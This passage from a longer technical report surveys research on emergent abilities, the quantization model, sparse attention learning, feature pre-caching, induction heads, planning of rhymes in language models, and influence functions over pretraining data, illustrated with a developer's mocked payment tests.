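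The objection is strong against the claim that something must change abruptly inside the model, but weaker against the claim that the model abruptly becomes more useful. A programmer who needs all ten tokens of a command to be right will find a model that succeeds nine times in ten far more useful than one that succeeds once in ten. Smooth scores can also hide large errors. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 may have only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. The survey also reports jumps on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, even under the smoother scores. It adds that a statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps would miss the jump in a family of four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%.

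### Abilities below a threshold of loss

Model size may be the wrong quantity to plot abilities against, since a small model trained on a lot of text can have the same loss as a larger one trained on less. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used loss instead. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, testing them at intervals on 12 benchmarks. They then trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

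Models of different sizes got about the same scores when they had the same loss. On eight benchmarks, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. None of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on these four. Du and colleagues therefore propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

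They also checked for the scoring effect. On the two exams, the probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved while the loss was still above the threshold, but it can improve without the model getting better at identifying the correct option. On a question with four options, a model that gives a randomly chosen option a probability of 1 has an expected Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The second model is only less overconfident. This weakens the Brier score as evidence that LaMDA's jumps were illusory.

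The value of 2.2 is specific to one mixture of text, one tokenizer and one architecture, so it shouldn't be applied to other models. Average loss over all tokens is also an odd predictor of a particular skill, since a rare inference like the one in the incident report barely changes it. The average probably tracks a model's overall progress, which would predict a particular skill if models trained on the same text acquire skills in roughly the same order.

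### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

A theory of exactly this kind comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given skill or not. A skill might be a fact, or a rule for continuing a numbered list. Training picks up the most often used skills first, and the k-th skill on the list helps with a share of tokens proportional to

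p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If every skill reduces the loss equally on the tokens where it helps, a model that has learned the first n skills still has the extra loss from all the rest. Adding up their shares gives a remaining loss proportional to n^−α. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^−α. This is a smooth power law like the second term of the Chinchilla formula, although it is made up of jumps, each too small to see in the average.

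The model can also be used to roughly predict when skills are learned. If the training steps a skill needs are proportional to 1/p_k, where p_k is the fraction of tokens it helps predict, a skill that helps with one token in 100,000 takes ten times as long to learn as one that helps with one in 10,000. Rare inferences would therefore be learned late, as weaker patterns were in Zhao's simplified model.

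Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, some much more frequent than others. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 included an odd number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, at different times, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Real text fits the theory less neatly. In Pythia, a family of open models from the group EleutherAI, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but for most tokens it fell gradually across several sizes. The theory can explain the gradual declines by assuming that those tokens draw on many skills, but a theory in which all learning is gradual could explain them too. When Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model's weights would change to predict each one better, the groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a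 number sequence. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the theory predicts −1.08. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could have been due to chance.

### Finding the right tokens to attend to

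In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues focused on the role of luck. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Each size has ten training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights, and each run has 154 saved copies of the model, or checkpoints.

Baherwani and colleagues followed four simple tasks, with one prompt for each. In copying, the prompt contains a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. In in-context repetition, the model has to supply the second half of a word that has already appeared in the prompt. In pattern completion, it has to supply the next entry in a numbered list. In indirect object identification, the text mentions Mary and John, and the model has to work out that John is giving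 something to Mary, not to himself. A run counted as having the ability if the correct token was the model's most probable one at the end of training. The researchers then searched the run's checkpoints for the first one where this was true.

At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to copy and others never did, although only the seed differed. All ten runs succeeded at 160 and at 410 million weights. Runs of the same size also learned at quite different times, though larger models learned earlier on average. Identifying the indirect object was harder. With most seeds, models often failed to learn it even at around 124 million weights.

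Within a run, the change was abrupt. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, describes one run of a model with 410 million weights. The probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between checkpoints, within 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) of a 143,000-step run. Because this probability is a continuous measure on a single token, neither a pass mark nor a long answer can have caused the jump.

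Baherwani and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the checkpoints just before and just after the change. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights it gives to earlier positions. Before the change, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly across earlier positions. Afterwards, in the copying task, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy. These patterns are called sparse because nearly all the weight falls on a few positions.

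The researchers then ran the older checkpoint on the same prompt but forced selected heads to use the newer checkpoint's attention patterns. Replacing the 16 patterns with the largest effect recovered most of the gain, while replacing fewer recovered less. So the rest of the older network could already produce most of the gain when given the newer attention patterns. The test doesn't show how long the rest of the network took to learn this, and the researchers chose the heads for their effect on that same prompt. Across different copying prompts, the sets of important heads overlapped on average about five times as much as chance would predict, but in one of the seven runs the overlap was barely above chance.

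Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built two artificial tasks with known correct patterns. In the first, a network is given S random bits and has to predict S new ones. Each new bit depends on whether s particular earlier bits contain an odd number of ones. With S = 8, a one-layer transformer could learn the task for every value of s. With S = 16 it struggled when s was near the middle of the range, and with S = 32 it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except when each new bit depended on a single earlier bit or on all of them. The number of possible patterns is also largest in the middle of the range. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. The network seems to be searching through these patterns with almost no signal until it is close to the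 right one.

The second task used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The rule varied between examples, so a four-layer network had to infer it from earlier rows. Longer rows don't change the rule or the pattern, but they add more irrelevant cells around the three relevant ones. As the rows grew, the loss stayed flat for longer before it dropped, and with 512 cells per row no network made any progress in 10,000 steps. Each training step used the same number of tokens, so longer rows also meant fewer examples per step, which could explain some of the delay.

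In both tasks the researchers removed the bottleneck by adding a fixed bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions. The flat stretch in the cellular automata task then shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length. Without the bonus, a network had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps on a version of the bit task with S = 16 and s = 8. With it, that version took fewer than 1,000 steps. The number of examples was therefore probably not the main problem.

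The architecture also mattered. Adding attention heads helped more than making each head larger, perhaps because each extra head is another chance to find the right pattern. That would help explain why larger models learn earlier and more reliably. Extra layers made the bit task harder. An older design called MLP-Mixer, which combines positions through fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the bit task about ten times as efficiently as a transformer but did worse on the cellular automata.

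Rosie Zhao and colleagues found a similar split between random seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). Their small models for addition fell into two groups even under a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer. A graph with one run per size can therefore show a jump just because the larger model had a luckier seed. Across many runs, the share that succeeds can rise gradually with size even if each run either succeeds or fails outright.

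These results also show that loss is an imperfect guide to which abilities a model has acquired. Pythia runs of the same size ended with similar losses but different abilities. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss performed very similarly, but their benchmarks average over many questions, which can hide differences in individual skills. Baherwani and colleagues caution that all their Pythia models have fewer than a billion weights and that the tasks are simple. Nobody knows yet whether the same search for attention patterns delays more complex abilities in larger models.

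### What follows for tests and objections

None of the tasks that Wei and colleagues classified requires a model to propose a test for a system or to object to a premise that nobody asked about. Among the most similar tasks, models performed at chance until PaLM on automatic debugging, detecting logical fallacies, spotting anachronisms and judging whether the available information is sufficient. No model did better than chance on a task about what sentences presuppose or on writing programs to a specification. These results are for the models of 2022, on tasks that stated their questions directly. But when the developer at the online shop asks about Tuesday or Thursday, a good reply has to raise a different question.

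Most of the reported jumps also come from prompts that include worked examples. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the apparent emergence to a combination of learning from such examples, memory and knowledge of language. The developer's message contains no examples of good objections, so a curve of ability against model size measured with worked examples might not apply to it.

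Scoring could easily make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump here. Suppose a grader accepts a reply only if it states that the mock proves little, proposes a test against the real payment service and doesn't yet choose a day. If the three parts are independent, raising the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the pass rate from 13% to 73%. Scoring each part separately over many sampled replies would show whether the underlying change was gradual.

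The attention results suggest one way an ability might appear suddenly. The word "mocked" has to influence a reply that starts after the message ends, and in a real session thousands of tokens of code and test logs may separate the two. If models learn to pick out that word the way they learn the artificial tasks, the ability could appear late and abruptly, and at different times in different training runs. This is a conjecture, because it extends results on copying numbers to a much harder judgement.

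Plotting how proposing tests or spotting flawed assumptions changes with scale would require base models of several sizes, because post-training can produce either behaviour at a size where pre-training alone does not. Error correction improves with pre-training compute, but a model can correct a mistake that has been flagged and still fail to question a user's flawed assumption. Each size would also need several training runs with different random seeds. Ten runs are affordable at 410 million weights, but a model that small is unlikely to give useful advice about a checkout system, and ten runs of a model large enough to do so would be extremely expensive.

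## What does the training signal build inside a model?

In the developer's message, the token after "mocked" is a comma. The fact that the tests never reached the real payment service doesn't help predict that comma. It becomes useful only when the reply begins, several tokens later. Training scores the prediction at each position against the next token, so one might expect the vector at "mocked" to contain only what helps predict the comma.

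Trained transformers compute many features that have no immediate use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, attribute these features to how gradients from the loss reach the weights. They treat a feature as a direction w in the model's vector space at one layer and position, and projecting the vector there onto w gives the feature's value. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some perfect next-token predictor could do without it.

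### Three routes for the gradient

Choose one position and one layer, and call the vector there r. The gradient can reach the weights by three routes:

- **Direct learning** starts from the loss on the very next token and passes through r. If r at "mocked" predicts the comma badly, this part of the gradient improves it.
- **Pre-caching** starts from the loss on a later token. Attention lets later positions take up information from r, so an error on the first word of the reply can flow back through attention and change how the network computes the vector at "mocked".
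- **Circuit sharing** bypasses r. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that the network learned because it helps at some positions will also appear at others where it doesn't.

To separate these parts, Rofin and colleagues compute the gradient normally and then again while treating r as a constant. The second calculation gives the shared part. The difference between the two is what passed through r, and it counts as direct or pre-cached depending on which token's loss it came from. The three parts add up exactly to the whole:

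∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

Each term in the loss concerns a single next token, but the loss is summed over the whole document, so training rewards a model for preparing information it will need later.

The same split can show where a particular feature came from. The researchers train a model and fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the vector's entries that comes as close as possible to some property of the input. The probe's weights supply the direction w. They then repeat the training run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. At each step they measure how far the feature still is from its final value:

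R = ½ × (w·r_now − w·r_final)²

A route's influence on the feature is the amount by which its share of each update reduces R, added up over the run. The method requires a second training run, so it takes too much compute to use on large models.

Rofin and colleagues first tried this on artificial tasks where they knew what a network had to compute. In one, a two-layer transformer reads ten random tokens and then predicts which token most often followed "A". The natural solution is for the first layer to mark every token that comes after an "A" and for the second layer to collect the marked tokens. During the random part, the mark is useless for predicting the next token, because that token is random. When the researchers blocked pre-caching, accuracy on the first answer fell from about 99% to 76%. On an easier task, predicting the most frequent token overall, one layer of attention is enough,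 and networks without pre-caching still scored at least 96%. On both tasks, the useless features were weakest when the researchers blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing.

### Induction heads and learning from a prompt

Language models contain a well-known circuit with a similar two-step structure. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later has "Mrs" again. An attention head in an early layer records in the vector at "Okafor" that the previous token was "Mrs". At the repeated "Mrs", a second head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to the position with that information and raises the probability of "Okafor". Baherwani and colleagues saw attention patterns like these two form abruptly in their copying task.

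Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning. According to Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), the initial evidence came from small attention-only transformers with one to three layers. As induction heads formed during training, these networks got better at using long contexts, measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Removing the heads made this difference smaller.

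Most people use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from examples, which is different from having a lower loss late in a text. Yin and Steinhardt tested both in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples to obscure the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with unshuffled answers. If the right answer became more likely, that head carried information about the task.

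They then disabled groups of heads by fixing each head's output at its average across tasks, leaving alone the heads that scored high on both measures. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples about as little as disabling random heads did, while disabling function-vector heads reduced it substantially. In most of the models, disabling induction heads affected the loss at late tokens more than disabling function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three further models.

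The two kinds of head may still be related. Several heads began as induction heads and became function-vector heads during training, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads, the simpler circuit, make function-vector heads easier to learn. Induction heads also depend on other parts of the network, including heads that match the current context with earlier ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing a set of these matching heads made the models' predictions worse and misdirected their induction heads, far more than zeroing random heads did.

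These experiments used real language models, so the result doesn't depend on artificial data. However, the largest model had 7 billion weights, and the tasks were short exercises with one correct answer. A function vector is a good candidate for the inferred latent variable in Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning. The ablations show that the network relies on this vector, but they don't show that the network weighs alternatives by probability.

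### The board inside OthelloGPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, and the legal moves depend on which discs lie where. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained on lists of moves to predict legal next moves, without being shown the board or told the rules. Kenneth Li and colleagues found that its vectors nevertheless encode the state of the board. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) summarises later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, which showed that this encoding is linear and that researchers can manipulate it. A linear probe can read off the disc on each square. If a researcher edits the vector to change the encoded colour of a disc, the network's predictions change even though the list of moves is the same.

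The edit is much better evidence than the probe, because a probe can find information that a network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) stress this point in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. If changing the internal board changes the predicted moves, the network uses at least the edited part of the board.

Rofin and colleagues report that Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in work from 2024 and 2025, found OthelloGPT's world model to be fragile, especially for different boards that share the same legal next moves. A network could predict the next move perfectly by sorting boards according to their legal moves and ignoring everything else. It would then have rules for producing legal moves but no coherent picture of the game.

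Rofin and colleagues trained their own OthelloGPT on about 5 million random games to see where the encoding comes from. They called an occupied square useful at a given moment if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. Probes read useful squares more accurately than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each route's influence, where a positive number means that the route helped to build the feature:

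| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning had no detectable effect on squares that don't matter for the next move, but pre-caching and circuit sharing still built a weaker encoding of them. This makes sense, because a disc that is irrelevant now may determine which moves are legal ten turns later. The weaker encoding also reconciles the finding that probes can recover the whole board with the finding that the recovered board is least reliable on those squares.

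The result comes from one training run of a small network, and the influence estimates were noisy and cover only the 16 central squares. Othello also has a known board to compare with, which ordinary text lacks. The argument for extending the result to language models therefore relies on the training objective they share with the Othello network. By that argument, a language model should encode the difference between a mock and a real service well in the kinds of text where that difference often changes the next words, and less reliably elsewhere.

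### From children's stories to code

Rofin and colleagues also trained small networks on simple children's stories, with and without pre-caching. The loss was 2.53 nats with it and 3.29 without, so coherent text requires some preparation for later tokens. Grammar doesn't seem to be the reason, since probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well in both sets of networks. At least in the middle layers, pre-caching had more influence than direct learning on a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is. This was the only feature beyond grammar that they tested, so it's unclear what else the preparation was for.

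The researchers used a less compute-intensive method for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. This method needs only the finished model. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, splits each vector into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers set one feature to zero at one position and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Q is the total change at later tokens divided by the change at the next token.

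Among 14,565 features, one for class and method definitions in program code had the highest Q, about 13,700, and one for web-page code that refers to scripts and stylesheets had the lowest, 0.002. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes than in the middle. Amplifying features with a high Q made the model write more code. This fits how programs work, since the first line of a function limits what can come many lines later.

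The link to formal reasoning is somewhat loose. Language models wrote and sorted the feature descriptions, and the category includes text structure, so it can include a feature for "colons or punctuation marks". Q also describes how the finished model uses a feature, which may not reflect which route produced it.

Finally, the researchers checked which features help to predict tokens further ahead. They expected features with a high Q to do so, but the correlation was negative. It therefore seems that upcoming words can be read from a vector in Gemma 2 mostly as a by-product, because features that help to predict the next token also carry information about later tokens.

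### Planning a rhyme

Rhymed verse provides a good test of planning because the last word of a line has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it produced a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

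*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic team's interventions at the line break. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well. When the team added a feature for "green", the model ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time. But the team found planned-word features in only about half of the poems it examined. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in a proprietary model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

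Maar and colleagues therefore devised a simpler test and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's vectors over many lines that rhyme with, say, "pain", did the same for "sick", and added the difference between the two averages to the vector at a single token near the end of the first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then took the new rhyme about as often as it would normally have taken the original one. The earlier words in the line often changed too. For example, the ending of one line by Gemma 2 9B changed from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". The researchers also deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with a billion or more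 weights.

That conclusion depends on what counts as planning. Their method picks whichever token and layer give the largest effect, and this can be the last word of the first line. That word contains the rhyme sound, so changing its vector resembles changing the poem's first line. Ma and Rui tested that word and the line break separately, replacing the vector at each with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Replacing it at the line break switched up to 63% of the lines written by Gemma 3 27B to the other poem's rhyme. It had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, although a probe could detect the rhyme there too. Those models apparently retrieve the rhyme from the first line's last word when they generate the rhyming word. In Gemma, five attention heads carried most of the information from that word to the line break.

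Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. Their simplest test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. Among the Qwen3 models they traced, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest consistently chose "an", and the smallest always chose "a". Disabling the features for "accountant" and similar words made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped the 4-billion and 8-billion models to choose it. When the Qwen3 models wrote couplets, they often represented a rhyming word early but seldom shaped the line towards it.

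This finding is in tension with that of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models. One possible reason is that a difference averaged over many lines also captures how the two groups differ in topic and wording, and those differences could change the middle of a line without any planned word. Together, the experiments give good evidence that a 14-billion-weight model plans one word ahead, and evidence from a few larger models that a planned rhyme can shape a whole line. They also suggest that models plan only on tasks that need it. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. None of the experiments shows that a model proposing an end-to-end test plans the test's steps before writing them.

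### Concepts a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method that looks for any unspoken concept with a one-token name, including rhymes. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work, and the full paper is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to a vector would affect the network's final vectors at the same position and later ones, and average this effect over a thousand prompts. Combining this average with the network's last step gives one direction per vocabulary token. A vector that points along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, in general, to write "spider" at some point. The researchers call the part of a vector that these directions capture its J-space component.

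When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in its middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the vector with the one for "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the matching answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model was using the intermediate concept before it had the answer, and "spider" was not simply carrying a trace of "8". The same technique worked on a couplet, where replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning".

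The J-space component accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance in the model's representation of the unspoken intermediate concepts, yet swapping it alone changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping everything else changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the J-space component fixed.

Not every computation uses the J-space. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice exams barely changed. Accuracy on two-step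 questions fell, and reached almost zero when they removed these directions across the widest range of layers. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, probably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

To object to the developer's claim, a model would also need an intermediate step that the message leaves out, which is that a mock's replies reveal little about the real service. This step may work like the one from webs to spiders. In one of the paper's examples, the lens showed the model registering a bug in code it was reading. But nobody has run the exchange experiment on a case like the checkout message.

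These are large commercial models, so size is less of a concern than with OthelloGPT. But they have all been through post-training, so the experiments can't show that next-token prediction alone built the J-space. The paper's comparison with a base model suggests that post-training changes what the J-space contains. After post-training, reactions such as safety concerns appear there while the model is still reading the user's message.

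The swaps also fail often. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. In its basic form, the lens also detects only concepts that a single token can name, such as "spider". With a longer thought such as "the tests never reached the payment service", it could at best pick up pieces, such as "fake".

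## Where in the training text do tests and objections come from?

If a model connects the word "mocked" with doubt about a test, it most likely learned this from text in which people expressed such doubts. The files of a software project often include tests, but seldom explain why anyone wrote them. Programmers are more likely to give reasons when they disagree. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, a programmer proposes a change through a pull request, which others review before the change is added to the project. A reviewer might write, "These tests only exercise the mock. Can you run one against the real service?" A bug report, which GitHub calls an issue, usually lists the steps that reproduce a fault and the expected and actual results, which is most of what a test needs. A post-mortem, which a company writes after an outage, typically names the cause and a check that would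 have caught it.

On question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, the most useful reply to "How do I do this?" is sometimes that doing it won't solve the problem. In a report on a scientific paper, a referee may object that the experiment can't support the conclusion, which is essentially what the shop's developer needs to hear. In all these documents the objection follows the claim, so a model has to predict the objection from the claim and the text before it.

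### How much of the text is like this?

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives detailed figures for a family of open code models. The largest, with 15 billion weights, had a training set of 913 billion unique tokens:

| Kind of text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Files from code repositories | 775.5 | 84.9% |
| Pull requests, with code reviews | 19.5 | 2.1% |
| Issues | 11.1 | 1.2% |
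| Stack Overflow questions and answers | 10.3 | 1.1% |
| Everything else | 96.9 | 10.6% |

Reviews, issues and Stack Overflow threads make up about 4.5% of the training set, or 41 billion tokens. The developers filtered out pull requests that nobody had approved or merged, so the set lacks reviews that persuaded a programmer to abandon a change. A model trained on it therefore learns mostly from objections to changes that were later accepted.

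In *CAT-LM*, Rao, Jain and colleagues (2023) counted 3.0 million test files among 15.5 million Python and Java files, or 19%. The files came from GitHub projects with at least ten stars, a rough sign of popularity, so the share could be different in other code. About half of the projects had no tests. Developers usually train models on each file separately, so a test may appear without the code it checks. Rao and colleagues put each test file directly after the matching code file when they could find one. Their model, with 2.7 billion weights, wrote more valid tests than a general code model with 16 billion. The models differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that the arrangement of the text matters as well as the amount.

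A test file also records one developer's choices. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that pairs of code and tests teach common patterns for checking results, but the tests can be incomplete. If most developers mock the payment service, a model trained on their tests will learn to mock it too.

Figures for general-purpose models are much less detailed. In the text that Ettinger and colleagues assembled to pre-train Olmo 3, web pages make up 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and GitHub code 6.9%. The breakdown doesn't list code reviews, issues, post-mortems or referee reports separately, and it sorts web pages by topic, not by format. The quality filter for web pages relied on a classifier whose examples of good text included questions with explanatory answers and conversations with chatbots, so the mixture favours pages that resemble an assistant's answers even before mid-training.

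*Organize the Web* (2025) provides a tool that could fill part of this gap. It sorts web pages into 24 formats, one of which combines comment sections and discussion forums. *DoTA-RAG* (2025) applied the tool to 15 million documents from FineWeb, a large web collection. The biggest groups were news articles (17.4%), personal blogs (15.6%) and product pages (14.9%), so comments and forums can't make up more than 14.9% of that sample. Many of those threads probably don't correct a premise. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a dataset that includes the comments on Stack Exchange questions and answers but lets users of the data leave them out. Developers who do so could unintentionally remove many corrections, because people often use comments to question a premise.

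### Influence functions

These shares don't show which documents a model relies on when it objects, because a rare kind of text may affect its replies more than a common one. The direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the replies, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model.

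The method asks how the output would change if one document counted slightly more in the training loss. Let ε be the extra weight given to document x. If the model's weights θ minimize the loss, the minimum moves by about

Δθ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the document's loss. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Combining this shift with the gradient of the reply's loss gives the document's influence on the reply:

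I(x, reply) = ∇L(reply)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(x)

A positive score means that giving the document more weight would make the reply more probable.

In an invented example, a model has two weights. The document's gradient is (3, 1), the reply's gradient is (1, 2), and the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second. The document's influence on the reply is 3 × 1 / 10 + 1 × 2 / 0.5, or 4.3. Nearly all of it comes from the second weight, although the document's gradient is larger on the first. Moving the first weight would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training text, so one document can hardly shift it.

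For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, for example by treating the layers as independent. They still need a gradient for every document, so ranking the whole pre-training text for one question takes about as much computation as pre-training did.

### Copying an answer or learning a procedure

A model might object to the developer's plan by copying an answer from its training text, if that text contained nearly the same exchange about a mocked payment service. Or it might apply a procedure it learned from many documents, such as checking whether a test involved the thing a claim is about. Only a procedure would help in a case nobody has written about.

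Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference in simple mathematics. The study is now fairly old, and its models are well behind current ones. They were two versions of Command R, from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The researchers sampled 5 million pre-training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in all. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line, plus two-step arithmetic for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. Ruis and colleagues ranked every document by its influence on each answer and searched the top 500 for the answer itself:

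| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

They attribute the larger model's lower factual figure to more obscure questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500, so the low reasoning figures aren't simply due to answers missing from the sample.

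The researchers also compared the rankings for different questions. A document that strongly influenced one slope question tended to strongly influence others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions showed no such overlap, and neither did most control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. Some of the overlap came from the way the models laid out their steps. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line.

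Code had a large influence on the reasoning answers. Among the documents that most raised an answer's probability, text from Stack Exchange was about ten times as common as in the training text, and other code about twice as common. The pattern was similar among the documents that most lowered it, so more code won't necessarily improve the answers. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* calls the evidence that code improves reasoning in other fields ambiguous.

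The sample was a tiny part of the pre-training text and may have missed the most influential documents. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the top-ranked documents were so relevant. They didn't examine the fine-tuning data, and their calculation ignored the attention weights. Judging a developer's evidence also differs from calculating a slope because it has no fixed procedure.

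### Work since then

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) ranked passages from an entire corpus of 160 billion tokens, rather than a sample, for a model with 8 billion weights. To make this practical, they compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stored it for use with thousands of factual questions. They tested the rankings by training the model for one extra step on a retrieved passage and measuring how much the probability of the right answer changed.

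Passages with high influence scores raised this probability more than passages from BM25, a standard keyword search, but BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many influential passages only mentioned similar names or relations. A passage can evidently affect an answer without containing it, so the absence of an answer from the top 500 documents is not enough to show that a model used a procedure. The overlap between slope questions is better evidence that a model did so.

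Changing the training text gives more convincing evidence than ranking it. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained first on abstract procedural data later did better on two benchmarks of commonsense reasoning. Such data is unlikely to contain the benchmark answers, so something more general must have carried over. It may just have been a better starting point for later training.

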